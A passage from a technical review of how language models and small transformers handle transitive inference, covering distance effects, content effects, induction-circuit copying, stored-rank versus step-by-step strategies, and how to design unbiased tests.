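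The models did best on congruent problems and worst on incongruent ones, with problems that used random strings in between. Some models were right less than half the time on incongruent problems, which is worse than guessing.

A little algebra shows what this pattern can reveal. Suppose a model answers from its knowledge of real objects on a share k of the questions, and works from the premises on the rest, where it is right with probability a. Its knowledge is always right on congruent problems and always wrong on incongruent ones, so its accuracy should be:

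- congruent: k + (1 − k)a
- random strings: a
- incongruent: (1 − k)a

The gap between congruent and incongruent problems is then k. If a is 80% and k is 30%, the model scores 86% on congruent problems, 80% on random strings and 56% on incongruent ones. With the same a, the incongruent score falls below 50% once k passes 37.5%. A model that was merely confused by the premises would score about 50%, so a score below chance is a clear sign that the model often ignored them.

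The sum assumes that a model's knowledge always agrees with the order in the problem, which is doubtful. Gemini Pro supplied the sizes and was also one of the models tested, so a "congruent" problem is one that matches Gemini Pro's own estimates. Other models' estimates may differ for objects of similar size, which would make the gap smaller than k.

ReCogLab's experiment and Lampinen and colleagues' comparison problems both used statements about size that contradict common knowledge, but accuracy changed clearly only in the longer problems. Lampinen and colleagues had expected content effects to be larger when a task takes more reasoning. A model may fall back on its prior knowledge when it has trouble connecting many premises, but it has little need to when it can copy the answer from one premise.

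### Contradictions and missing information

Nearly all the human experiments give premises that are consistent and determine the order. Liu and colleagues also tested models on premises that are inconsistent or leave the order undetermined. In one experiment, they took a consistent set of statements about people's ages and added one that made a loop, such as A is older than B, B is older than C and C is older than A. The model had to say whether the set was consistent. No single statement in a loop is wrong, and the question doesn't name anyone, so the model has no hint about which statements to check.

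Larger models were better at detecting contradictions. GPT-4o missed the contradiction in 26.7% of the inconsistent sets and reported one in only 2.9% of the consistent sets, so it erred towards "consistent", while Gemini Flash erred towards "inconsistent". Gemini Pro did best and made both kinds of error about equally often. Gemma-2B wrongly reported a contradiction in 93.3% of the consistent sets, close to the 100% it would reach by calling every set inconsistent.

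In the other experiment, the premises formed a tree, and some questions could not be answered from them. The premises that make Morley's shortcut fail, in which Rosa is taller than both Ben and Ivy, are a small tree. Liu and colleagues told the models to answer yes, no or unknown.

When a question had an answer, the models did much better if it was "yes". If the same comparison was reversed so that the right answer was "no", they often answered "unknown". When they wrongly gave a definite answer to a question that had none, it was more often "yes" than "no". Liu and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever they are asked.

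The bias matters because many transitive inference tests use yes-or-no questions. A test in which most right answers are "yes" would make a biased model look better than it is. Newer models can also have this bias. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the questions about who was to the left or right of whom, although half of the right answers were "no".

### Later results with the framework

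The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now well behind the best, so the limit of about six steps describes models of 2024. Geerts and colleagues tested the effect of congruence on models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 families, using 1,000 newly generated 20-item ReCogLab problems for each condition. They allowed only yes-or-no answers and turned off the models' written reasoning or set it to the minimum. These models still did better on congruent problems than on incongruent ones. Two members of the ReCogLab team, Andrew Liu and Kimberly Stachenfeld, took part in the study, so the replication was not independent.

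Geerts and colleagues also added problems in which real objects came in a shuffled order. This is a useful control because relying on real sizes gives the right answer about half the time in a shuffled order but never in a reversed one. They used the same problems to test whether a model does better if the prompt mentions a number line.

It is harder to tell how much the limit on distance has changed. Jiang and Zhai consider ReCogLab especially close to their own test, which uses much longer lines. In that test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 used little or no written reasoning and were right at least 94% of the time on questions about who is in front of whom, with up to 128 people in the line. But a single premise can settle a question about the two ends of a line, so these scores show that newer models can handle far more text than those of 2024, not that they can connect more than six links without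 writing them down.

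## Transformers taught only neighbouring pairs, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch know which comparisons were in its training data, while outsiders don't know this about GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. If the network was trained only on adjacent pairs, a right answer about B and D must come from the way it generalises. Training takes only minutes, and researchers can switch off parts of the network to see what changes.

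Geerts and colleagues used small transformers to compare an order stored in the weights with an order given in the prompt. They posted their paper in 2025 and have since revised it.

### One order in the weights, a new order in each prompt

The items were images of handwritten characters. An existing image-recognition network turned each image into a list of numbers for the transformer. The transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each, units that set how much each part of the input contributes to what the network computes next. Each input had 12 pairs of images, each followed by a label (+1 if the first image ranked higher, −1 if the second did), and then a final pair whose label the transformer had to supply.

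In the weights version, the same seven images kept the same order throughout training. The 12 pairs in the prompt were unrelated images with random labels, so they gave no information about the order. In the context version, every prompt had seven new images in a new order, so the network could not store the order in its weights. The 12 pairs were the six adjacent pairs, each shown both ways round with the correct labels. In both versions, the final pair was always adjacent during training, and Geerts and colleagues then tested all 21 pairs.

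The network with a fixed order beat chance at every symbolic distance, and did better on pairs further apart and on pairs with an end item. Geerts and colleagues examined the numbers it computed just before answering, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which those numbers vary most across pairs. The main direction accounted for about 41% of the variation. Along it, the pairs ran in order from GA at one end to AG at the other, with adjacent pairs in the middle. Adjacent pairs therefore lay close to the border between the two answers, where a small disturbance can make the answer wrong.

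The network that had to use its prompt improved suddenly after about 12,000 of its 40,000 training steps and then did very well on adjacent pairs. But on the six distant pairs without an end item, such as B and D, it did no better than guessing. It beat chance on pairs with A or G, which doesn't require inference. A appears in the prompt with only one other image and always wins, so a network can learn to choose any item like that. Bryant and Trabasso had the same worry about testing children with three sticks.

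Making the network deeper or adding the extra processing layers of a standard transformer made no difference. But when Geerts and colleagues also included distant pairs in the training questions, the network learned to infer their order from the prompt, though this took longer than learning the adjacent pairs. So the architecture can do in-context transitive inference. When every training question was about an adjacent pair, the answer was already in the prompt, so the network could answer without inferring anything.

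### How the network copied its answers

The network trained on adjacent questions had developed an induction circuit, a copying mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. For example, a prompt might contain the pair CD with the label +1 and end with CD again. In the first layer, a head at each label takes in information from the pair just before it, so the +1 now carries information about CD. In the second layer, a head at the final CD attends mostly to the label with the matching information and copies the +1. If the final pair is BD, no label carries matching information, so the circuit has nothing to copy.

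Geerts and colleagues scored each second-layer head by subtracting its average attention to the incorrect labels from its attention to the correct one. These scores rose sharply at the moment the network's performance jumped.

When they then removed heads one at a time, only the loss of head 4 had much effect, although that head did little copying itself. When they removed every head except head 4 and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head copied. They concluded that head 4 passes on information the network needs while the other heads do the matching. Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether the head they kept was head 4 or head 0, so the special role of head 4 is less certain than the link between copying and accuracy. The success of the fixed-order network and the failure of the prompt-based one both held up in ten separate training runs, but the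 analysis of heads covers only one run.

### Practice with linear regression

Geerts and colleagues next trained a network on linear regression, a task with no ranking in it. Each prompt gave 12 examples of an input x and an output y, where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a little noise. The network had to predict y for a new x. The weights changed with every prompt, so the network had to work them out from the examples. After 50,000 training steps, the researchers gave it the prompts about ranked images, with no further training.

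The network now inferred the order of distant pairs, and it showed the distance and end-item effects. Its attention spread over the whole prompt, and Geerts and colleagues found no induction circuit. The pairs again lay in order of distance along the main direction, which accounted for about 72% of the variation.

This works because a pair of images is two lists of numbers side by side. A linear rule takes a weighted sum of all the numbers, which is one amount from the first image plus another from the second, so it in effect gives each image a score. Scores that fit the adjacent pairs also rank the distant ones. Lippl and colleagues had shown this for networks that learn by changing their weights, and here the network did something similar from its prompt.

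| Training | Distant pairs without an end item | Distance effect |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, adjacent questions only | Above chance | Yes |
| New order in each prompt, adjacent questions only | Chance | No |
| New order in each prompt, distant questions too | Above chance | No |
| Linear regression, no ranking | Above chance | Yes |

The network in the third row could make transitive inferences from its prompt but showed no distance effect, so a language model that shows no distance effect may still be able to infer the order. The result in the last row is less surprising given that a network that fits a linear rule to labelled pairs is already ranking the items. Geerts and colleagues restored transitive inference by choosing a practice task whose solution has an order built into it.

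### Items on a line

Singh studied how networks that store the order in their weights encode single items. The networks had one layer and about 50,000 weights. They learned lists of 10, 15 or 20 items from adjacent pairs alone, and Singh tested them on all the other pairs. A 15-item list has 14 training pairs and 91 test pairs.

Each item has a vector of 32 numbers (64 for the longest list of items) that the network adjusts as it learns. The vectors started out in no particular order. At the point in training when the network did best on distant pairs, they lay close to a single line, and for 15 items their positions on it had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ranks. The network's confidence in its answer also grew with symbolic distance, even when it no longer made mistakes.

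Singh explains the line by weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. If the network compares two items by their positions along one direction, any part of a vector that points elsewhere adds to the penalty without improving the answer, so the solution with the smallest penalty puts every item on the line. It also spaces them evenly, because a gap wider than the training pairs require increases the penalty. In the trained networks, however, the gaps were wider near the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items appearing in only one training pair each, but the proof already includes that fact and still gives equal gaps. A better candidate explanation is the pair-specific memory in the theory of Lippl and colleagues, which also widens the gaps near the ends.

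The networks learned the training pairs almost at once, but began to answer distant pairs correctly only later, as the line formed. With further training, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse. Without weight decay, the line never formed. Singh tuned the weight decay for each list length and reports every result from the best point in training, chosen using the test pairs. The experiments show that a transformer can form a line, but not that it will do so without this help or keep the line afterwards.

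Singh found that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B represents size words, from "tiny" to "gigantic", roughly along a line, as it does digits. The two lines point in almost unrelated directions, so the model does not seem to have one general scale for order. The digit 0 is far from the other nine, perhaps because people use it differently.

The weak correlation for the months, 0.41, may be due to chance and not to the calendar being a loop. Singh looked for the order along the three main directions of variation, and with 12 items the best of three random directions would reach a correlation of about 0.4 on average. The 0.81 for the digits is less likely to arise by chance. Singh did not alter the lines to see whether the model's answers changed, so it is unknown whether the model uses them to compare items.

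### Orders with an exception

In May 2026, Cheng and Lippl tested language models on the nine-item order with an exception, in which F beats D, forming a loop with E. Their theory predicts that a network will correctly order the items on either side of the loop, even when it wrongly ranks G above C.

The mistake comes from a trade-off between the size of the item scores and the size of the corrections that the network memorises for specific pairs. Suppose first that the network gives D, E and F the same score, 0. A, B and C then need scores of 3, 2 and 1, and G, H and I need −1, −2 and −3. The squares of these scores add up to 28. The network also has to memorise a correction of 1 for each of the three pairs in the loop, and the squares of these corrections add up to 3.

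Alternatively, the network can centre each ordered run on zero. A to D get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, F to I get the same four scores, and E gets 0. The squares of the scores then add up to only 10. But the scores put F far above D, so the corrections are larger and their squares add up to 16.5. C is at −0.5 and G at 0.5, which is the wrong way round. A network ends up somewhere between the two solutions. The more its coding favours memory for specific pairs, the less the corrections count against a solution, and the closer the network gets to the second.

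Cheng and Lippl tested this on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with 1 to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models, which means they trained the finished models further, on questions such as whether one sports team will beat another. Some of the teams were real baseball teams and others were invented, such as the Boise Noise and the Silverton Slides. They also used starting hands in poker, where one hand can be favourite against a second, the second against a third, and the third against the first. The transitive guess across such a loop usually turned out to be right, so it is reasonable to want a model to make it.

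When the order had no exception, the models generalised to untaught pairs, including those without end items. For sports teams, they did better on pairs further apart in the order and on pairs near the ends, at least when the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights or only its final layer. They did less well with LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources by restricting how the weights can change. Most models also did better with the true order of poker hands than with the reverse, so prior knowledge affected what they learned from new training as well as how they answered from a prompt.

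When the exception was included, the models still did well on pairs from the same side of the loop. On pairs from opposite sides, some did well and others fell below 50%, meaning they were consistently wrong rather than unsure. Making the ordered parts longer hurt performance more than making the loop longer, as the theory predicted.

Cheng and Lippl also tested a penalty that keeps the weights of the final layer close to their starting values. Developers use such penalties to keep a model from forgetting its earlier training. As the penalty increased, the models became less accurate on the pair A and C but never fell below chance, whereas on C and G they eventually chose G. Testing only for a distance effect on a clean list would not have revealed this weakness.

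### Answering at once or listing the chain

None of the networks described so far could write anything down before answering. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, February 2026) compared one-layer transformers that answered at once with others that first wrote out a chain of items. The items formed several separate chains of equal length, and the networks had to judge whether one item led to another. They trained on pairs up to a certain distance apart, not only neighbours, and were tested on pairs farther apart.

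The network that wrote before answering listed every other item in the second item's chain. Its accuracy on longer distances stayed high regardless of the number of chains. The network that answered immediately got worse quickly as the number of chains grew, because it had learned patterns that held only for the training distances.

On longer chains, networks did better by answering at once than by listing the chain. Doubling a network's width (the number of units in each layer) doubles the longest chain it can learn when it answers at once, but increases it only about 1.4 times when it lists the chain. Tong and colleagues found that these networks spread their attention evenly over the input, so in a chain of 30 items, the one item that settles the question supplies only about a thirtieth of what the network averages.

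The task is a weak test of order, though, because the wrong pairs in the experiments always combined items from two different chains and were never the right pair reversed. A network could therefore answer by learning which items belong together without learning which comes first, much as people can in von Hecker and colleagues' same-city task.

Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on more than 23 million statements in logic. Models that wrote out a proof did better than models that answered at once when the statements were varied and the proofs short. They did worse when the statements were alike and the proofs long, by as much as 50 percentage points on one set of problems. The cause there was probably different, since they often failed to finish their proofs.

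The proofs were fixed examples to imitate, whereas many current models learn to produce their own reasoning through trial and error. Written reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a great deal in Jiang and Zhai's test, so large models do not always do worse on long chains.

### From small networks to language models

The results agree most closely when the order is stored in the weights. Geerts and colleagues' two-layer network, Singh's one-layer networks and Cheng and Lippl's fine-tuned language models all learned from neighbouring pairs, and all did better, or were more confident, on distant pairs. These models differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a detail of one design. Russin and colleagues used the same kind of training, with one fixed seven-item order, for the networks they compared with people.

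The results for orders given in the prompt are harder to carry over to large language models. Geerts and colleagues' network learned to copy because every training question had its answer in the prompt. A large language model trains on text in which people also draw conclusions, so its training is closer to the third or fourth row of the table than to the second. The small network shows that a transformer can answer every question about the premises correctly without inferring anything from them, but it doesn't show which kind of training a given large model has had.

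To test language models directly, Geerts and colleagues added a sentence to the ReCogLab problems they had used to test the effect of congruence. They told the model to imagine the items either on a number line from smallest to largest or on a circle. On a circle, A can come before B and B before C without A coming before C, so they expected the circle to hurt performance.

The number line gave better results than the circle in every model except Gemma 1B, the smallest, where the circle was slightly better. Among the Gemma models, the line's advantage grew with model size, and Geerts and colleagues suspect that the smallest model could not use the instruction. The advantage was largest when the premises contradicted real sizes or put real objects in a shuffled order. When the premises agreed with real sizes, the two prompts gave similar results and both lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps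 because the models would have done better to rely on what they knew. The paper's main text mentions seven models, but its appendix lists nine, not including Gemma 1B, so it is unclear which models the averages cover.

Geerts and colleagues see this as confirmation of their small-network results, but the connection is weak. A prompt that places items on a circle "from smallest to largest" is confusing and could lower a model's score whether or not the model codes the items on a line. If models need the line when they can't rely on stored knowledge, the same should be true for random strings, about which they know nothing, but the effect was largest in the other two conditions. Geerts and colleagues did not examine the inside of any language model, and they say it remains unclear how such models perform transitive inference.

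## One test for people, small networks and language models, 2026

Geerts and colleagues could not say how language models work out an order from premises in a prompt. In November 2026, Russin and colleagues proposed an explanation for both models and people. They argued that a learner can make transitive inferences in two ways, one that produces the distance effect and one that produces its reverse. They tested this on people, small transformers and 22 language models, using versions of the same task.

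### Stored ranks and walks

In the geometric strategy, the learner works out every item's rank in advance. It can give any one item rank 0, then follow the premises upwards, adding 1 at each step, and downwards, subtracting 1. It can then answer any question by comparing two ranks, however far apart the items are.

Noise can make this comparison go wrong. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a right answer about items d steps apart is

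P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Accuracy therefore rises with distance.

In the algebraic strategy, the learner works through the premises when asked to compare two items, without storing ranks. If the items are neighbours, it uses the premise about them. Otherwise it starts at one item, picks a direction at random and moves from premise to premise. If it reaches the other item, the direction shows which one ranks higher. If it reaches the end of the order first, the other item must lie in the opposite direction, which also gives the answer.

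Russin and colleagues assume that the learner can take only K steps and that it guesses if it runs out. If the walk needs L steps,

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(L ≤ K)

They let K vary at random from 1 to 5. A walk towards the other item takes d steps, and a walk away from it continues to the end of the order. In an order of n items, with no questions about the two end items, the average walk between items that are not neighbours is (n − 1 + d)/4 steps. The table shows both formulas for nine items and σ = 3.

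| Symbolic distance | Stored ranks: correct | Walk: average steps | Walk: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 2.75 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 3.25 | 77.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 3.5 | 75% |

At distance 6, for example, the only possible pair is the second and eighth items. Half the walks go the wrong way and reach the end in one step, which is always within the limit. The other half need six steps, more than the limit ever allows, so the learner guesses and is right half the time. Overall it gets 75% right.

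Accuracy therefore rises with distance for a learner that compares ranks, but falls for one that steps through the items in between. More than half of that fall occurs between distances 1 and 2, because adjacent items have nothing between them to step through. Past distance 2, accuracy falls by only 2.5 points for each further unit of distance.

The fall in accuracy with distance also depends on the guessing rule. A walker with no limit on its steps would always be right and would only take longer at greater distances. If a walker that runs out of steps falls back on a rough sense of the ranks, as accurate as the stored ranks in the table, it would get 92% right at distance 2 and 99% at distance 6, which is the ordinary distance effect. Russin and colleagues use this rule for familiar items but assume a blind guess for new ones. Time is therefore a safer sign of walking than accuracy.

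They also argue that a learner has no reason to work out all the ranks in a new order, because it would have to read every premise to answer one question. This argument holds only if the learner will not be asked about the same order again.

### A learned order and new ones

In Experiment 1, 40 adults played an online game about which everyday objects a group of aliens preferred. They first had 100 training trials on one order of seven pictures, and every question was about two neighbours in that order. Below the question, a row of clues showed pairs of pictures with the preferred one on top. On ten trials, grey boxes hid the pictures in the clues. Accuracy on these rose from 53% early in training to 86% at the end, so people were memorising the order even though they could usually answer from the clues.

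The researchers also added extra pictures to the order, so that people sometimes had to combine clues to compare two neighbours. In the first half of training, people made more errors when there were more pictures between the two. In the second half this made little difference, which suggests that they had begun to rely on memory.

Two tests of 40 questions followed, without feedback. One used the learned pictures with the clues hidden. The other used new pictures in five new orders, with all the necessary clues on the screen. Neither test included questions about the ends of the displayed order.

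| | Learned order, clues hidden | New orders, clues shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 77% | 78% |
| Fitted accuracy at distance 1 | 74% | 94% |
| Fitted accuracy at distance 6 | 92% | 70% |
| Response times | 1.7 to 3.3 s | about 5 s for neighbours, 15 s at distance 6 |

The fitted figures are estimates for a typical participant from the researchers' statistical model. People did better on the neighbouring pairs they had learned than on pairs two steps apart, which the fitted figures don't reflect. People had memorised some of the pairs they practised as well as learning the order.

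People were about equally accurate on the two tests, but distance had opposite effects on the two. Accuracy followed the predicted pattern on both tests in only 22 of the 40 participants. Response times were much clearer. When participants had to use the clues, 39 of the 40 took longer over distant items. This is hard to explain if they had first put all the pictures in order, since they could then have compared any two equally fast.

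The times also rose faster than the formula predicts. In the fitted model, people took 5.5 seconds at distance 2 and 12.7 seconds at distance 6, or 2.3 times as long, while the average walk becomes only 1.4 times as long. People may not have noticed that they could answer once they reached the end of the order. If they went back and tried the other direction, the average walk would grow from 3.5 steps at distance 2 to 6.5 at distance 6, or 1.9 times, which is closer to the increase in times.

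Before the experiment, participants practised combining clues and had to pass several checks on the instructions. The result therefore shows how people answer when they know how to use the clues, and may not show how they would answer without that practice. In a last test, participants saw the learned pictures with clues that reversed the order. They followed the clues 72.5% of the time, and less often when the items were far apart.

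Psychologists had already found the reverse effect in people with depressive symptoms and in tasks that used relations such as coming from the same city. In this study, the same people showed both the usual effect and its reverse within one session. Russin and colleagues know of no animal that has shown the reverse effect.

### True and false statements about animals

Experiment 2 tested what happens when people already know an order. Each of 48 questions showed eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", in a scrambled order. People had to say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements were true for 49 people, while the other 50 saw statements that followed a new shuffled ranking of the animals on each question, so the right answer matched the real world half the time.

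People who saw true statements typically answered in 1.9 seconds, which is too little time to read eight sentences, so most of them must have relied on what they already knew. They were more accurate on distant pairs. People who saw shuffled statements typically took 10.3 seconds, and they were slower and less accurate on distant pairs.

| Shuffled statements | Answer agrees with the real world | Answer conflicts with it |
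|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 95% | 76% |
| Distances 2 to 6 | 83% to 87% | 56% to 61% |

Most of the decline is between pairs of neighbours and all other pairs, as in the formula for walks. This drop alone is weak evidence of walking, because anyone who finds it easier to read one statement than to combine several would show it. The steady rise in response times is again better evidence, and it was steepest among people who said they rarely or never relied on real-world knowledge.

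The shuffled version was much harder to finish. The researchers excluded 30 of the 80 people assigned to it, mostly for quitting or answering at chance, but only 3 of the 52 who saw true statements. The main differences remained when they included the people who had answered at chance. They also estimated how much unequal dropout could have biased the results and found that it could not explain them.

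### Transformers that learned to walk

The small transformers had four layers with eight attention heads each. Russin and colleagues first trained ten of them on problems drawn from 100 orders, with the premises in the prompt and a worked chain of steps before each answer. They then trained each network on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items, without worked steps. Like the people, the networks showed a distance effect on the learned order and a reverse distance effect on new orders, where they also needed more steps for distant pairs.

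This result is less informative than the human one, because the researchers had taught the networks with worked chains that started at one of the two items and copied out one premise after another. When the researchers changed the chains so that each step gave the relation inferred so far, such as "A over C" and then "A over D", the networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for near ones, so the number of steps depends on which method a network has learned.

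The scoring also favoured a reversal. For new orders, the researchers averaged accuracy over one to five steps of reasoning, the same range as K in their formula. A walk of one to five steps can't reach an item six steps away.

### Twenty-two language models

The 22 language models had 1 to 70 billion weights each, which outside researchers can download. Developers had trained ten of the models to reason before answering, while the other twelve did so only when prompted. In the test of new orders, each prompt contained ten premises about 11 people's heights, such as "Bob > Mike", in random order, followed by a statement to judge true or false. Another version used the populations of invented cities.

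In the test of familiar orders, the prompt had no premises, and the model compared countries by population or area, US states or cities by population, or animals by weight. The researchers asked only about the middle seven items, because some models did better on pairs near the ends of an order given in the prompt.

They first had the models answer at once, without written reasoning. Their main text reports that 15 of 18 models showed the distance effect on familiar orders and the reverse on new ones. Their appendix reports that 15 of 22 models showed the reverse effect on new orders. The two counts measure different things:

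| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 15 of 18 | 15 of 22 |
| Models left out | Four that did no better than chance on familiar orders | None |
| Measure | Slope across all six distances | Accuracy at distance 6 compared with distance 1 |
| What a model had to show | Both effects | The reverse effect on new orders only |

The four models left out were the two smallest Llama models, the smallest Qwen3 model and Phi-4-reasoning. Dropping them makes sense when testing for both effects, since a model that hasn't learned the populations can't show a distance effect for them. But the rule for leaving them out does not depend on their results on new orders, so the count of 22 is the better guide to how common the reversal is. The 15 models in one count may not be the same 15 as in the other.

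The reversal is common in models of this size when they answer immediately, but seven of the 22 did not show it. If each model were equally likely to show it or not, at least 15 would show it about 7% of the time. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so they are not 22 independent cases.

It is also a little surprising that models show it at all in this condition, because a model processes every premise before it answers and could in principle work out the ranks on the way. Russin and colleagues suggest two reasons why it might not. A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another, and a method that combines many premises in a single pass may be hard to learn.

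### How much reasoning distant pairs need

The researchers then let the models write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. They cut the reasoning off at ten different lengths and added the words "Therefore the answer is:". For each distance, they recorded the shortest length at which a model reached 90% of its best accuracy.

In 18 of 19 models, new orders took more reasoning than familiar ones, and distant pairs took more than near ones. Three other models had too few usable results to judge. In a simpler comparison, which was possible for 17 models, 15 used more text at distance 6 than at distance 1. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from accuracy, and it matches the human response times.

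The reasoning does not always look like the simple walk in the formula. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B had to decide whether Oklahoma ranked above Illinois, which takes four of the ten premises. In 693 tokens, it listed every premise, linked all 11 states into two overlapping chains, and checked its steps. Part of this is closer to working out the whole order and reading off the answer. Longer reasoning for distant pairs shows that they take more work, but the model may be doing that work in some other way.

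### When the model already knows the answer

The researchers also put premises in the prompt that ranked familiar items in their real order, in reverse or in a shuffled order. They told the models to use only the comparisons given. When they answered immediately, the models still did better with the real order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 cases (22 models times five kinds of item). The models with the most accurate knowledge of the real order tended to do worst when the premises reversed it.

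Reasoning with 1,024 tokens raised accuracy on reversed premises by at least 10 percentage points in 89 of the 110 cases. Models still sometimes relied on prior knowledge when reasoning. In one example, the premises linked all 11 states, but Qwen2.5-32B joined two of its chains with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real populations but contradicts the premises.

The small transformers did worse than the language models when the premises were reversed and they answered without reasoning. They scored below chance, which means they were answering from the order they had learned. The language models rarely scored far below chance, so their stored knowledge seems to have interfered with their use of the premises more than it replaced them.

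### Disabling one strategy at a time

Russin and colleagues tried to disable each strategy in Qwen3-32B to find out whether the two use different parts of a network. They looked for the direction in the model's internal coding along which familiar items lay in order, then erased each item's position on it at every layer. Separately, they disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, the ones that attended most to the relevant premises while the model reasoned.

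Erasing the rank direction made the model worse at comparing familiar items from memory but did not harm its answers after reasoning. Disabling the heads worsened its answers after reasoning but had little effect on its answers from memory. Erasing a random direction or disabling 32 random heads made little difference. The pattern was the same for countries, cities and US states, although each score came from only about 90 questions.

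Half of this contrast is unsurprising, because the memory test's prompt contained no premises for the premise-reading heads to use. The more informative half is that the model could still reason its way to the right answer after losing the direction that orders the items.

There is also a sign that the rank direction is not the only place where ranks are stored. When the researchers flipped it in the small transformers, the networks answered backwards, as expected if they were reading ranks from it. When they flipped it in Qwen3-32B, accuracy did not fall below chance, and writing a different order along that direction barely changed the model's answers.

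Disabling two such heads per network harmed reasoning in the small transformers, which the researchers compare to the difficulty Waltz and colleagues' patients had with scrambled premises. Networks that practised a new order with the heads disabled later did better from memory on untaught pairs, as people on midazolam had. The researchers chose the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks, but six of the other seven showed the same gain.

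### Why a learner might acquire one strategy or the other

Russin and colleagues explain the choice of strategy by the effort it takes. Learning an order takes a lot of effort once and makes every later answer easy, while walking takes effort on every question. In their illustration, learning an order takes 160 units of effort, and each comparison or step takes 1. For 500 questions with an average distance of 2.67, walking takes about 1,333 units. Learning and comparing ranks takes 660 units if all the questions concern one order, but about 16,400 if they are spread evenly over 100 orders.

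They tested this by training small transformers on 100 conflicting orders of the same items and varying how often each order came up. When all the orders were equally common, the networks became good at reasoning from premises but poor at answering from memory. When nearly all the training used one order, the result was the opposite. Networks did well on both tests when the most common order made up about 61% to 92% of the training.

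The networks faced no penalty for extra steps, however, so saving effort can't have driven their learning. Interference is a more likely cause, because a network that stores one order of some items has trouble storing a contradictory one. In another experiment, networks lost accuracy faster when they learned several conflicting orders of the same items than when they learned the same number of orders of different items.

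### Other explanations for the reversal

Wu and Deng had earlier found the ordinary distance effect with the premises in the prompt. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) also found it in *Position*, where they gave GPT-4o seven items and the six premises that link them. They used animals in their real order of size, animals in reverse order, and random strings, and they wrote the relation as either "bigger than" or ">". According to the version of *Position* submitted for review, accuracy rose with distance in all six conditions.

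The end items may explain this. Rane and colleagues tested every pair, including those with the first or last item. In a seven-item list, two of the five pairs at distance 2 contain an end item, but every pair at distance 5 or 6 does. A model can identify an end item without combining premises, because it appears in only one of them. GPT-4o also did best on the pairs stated in the prompt, so accuracy may have dropped for pairs two steps apart and then risen as more pairs included an end item. Russin and colleagues removed this shortcut by leaving out the end items, so their design is the better test of whether a model combines premises.

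GPT-4o also did a trained-pair task inside a conversation, in which it chose between two words and was told whether it was right. It mastered neighbouring pairs within three to five trials but got 40% right on untaught pairs, roughly chance. This resembles the result for the small network that learned to copy answers from its prompt.

After training on linear regression, the transformer tested by Geerts and colleagues inferred orders from premises in its prompt and showed the ordinary distance effect. A transformer can therefore work out something like ranks from new premises in a single pass. Large language models may do this too, since they do better when told to imagine a number line, but this is weak evidence because the comparison was with a prompt to imagine a circle, which is confusing. Walking from premise to premise is therefore only one way to use premises in a prompt, and a model's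 training may determine whether it works that way.

The distance effect on familiar orders is also less informative than the reversal. Russin and colleagues picked the items after testing candidates on Qwen3-32B, so that neighbours would be hard to tell apart and items six steps apart easy. In their main list of countries, each had about 1.6 times the population of the one before. Any model with a rough idea of populations should do better on larger ratios, as people do with the sizes of animals. This test shows how models compare quantities they know, which doesn't require inferring the order from neighbouring pairs.

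The results also do not show how the strongest models behave. The researchers used much newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help write their code, but did not test them. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes after long reasoning, which leaves no room for accuracy to fall with distance. To study the effect of distance in such models, researchers would have to measure or limit the reasoning used on each question.

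## What a transitive inference test for language models must control

A model can score well on a transitive inference test, or do better on items that are further apart in the order, without inferring anything. Researchers have found most of the ways this can happen, first with people and animals and then with language models, and each has a remedy. It is harder to find something to measure when a model gets every answer right, and to justify concluding that a model that makes human-like errors also reasons like a person.

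### Questions, names and premises

End items can produce a distance effect on their own. Suppose a model notices which items appear in only one premise, answers correctly when the question names one of them, and otherwise guesses. On a seven-item order it would get 70% right at distance 2, 75% at distance 3, 83% at distance 4 and 100% at distances 5 and 6. In a five-item order, questions about B and D avoid this problem but cover only one distance. It is better to use a longer order and ask only about the middle items, as in the test that Russin and colleagues gave to language models.

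Names should give no hint about rank. In *Position*, GPT-4o got 97% right when the items were animals in their real order of size, 92% when they were random strings and 78% when the animals were in reverse order. The 19-point gap between the two animal orders suggests that it answered about a fifth of the questions from what it knew about animals. People's names are safer but not neutral. In a problem about height, a model might guess that Ben is taller than Ivy because men are usually taller. Invented words, like those Raemaekers and colleagues used, avoid these hints if a program assigns them to ranks at random. Generating new problems from a seed also keeps the questions out of training data.

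Researchers should shuffle the premises, because in a sorted list the item that appears earlier is always nearer the same end. For each shuffle, they should record both Kendall's tau and the number of non-match pairs, which are premises after the first that share no item with any earlier premise. Foos and Sabol's students did much worse on sequences with non-match pairs, and τ alone does not show whether a sequence has one. For example, AB, CD, BC and BC, AB, CD both have a τ of 0.33, but only AB, CD, BC contains a non-match pair.

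The right answer should be "yes" half the time, and each item should come first in the question half the time. The simplest way to ensure both is to ask about every pair twice, once in each direction ("Is Rosa taller than Ben?" and "Is Ben taller than Rosa?").

A test needs to vary distance and the number of items separately. Longer orders allow greater distances but also require more premises and a longer text. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added items, so a test that lengthens the order to reach greater distances can't show which change made the problems harder.

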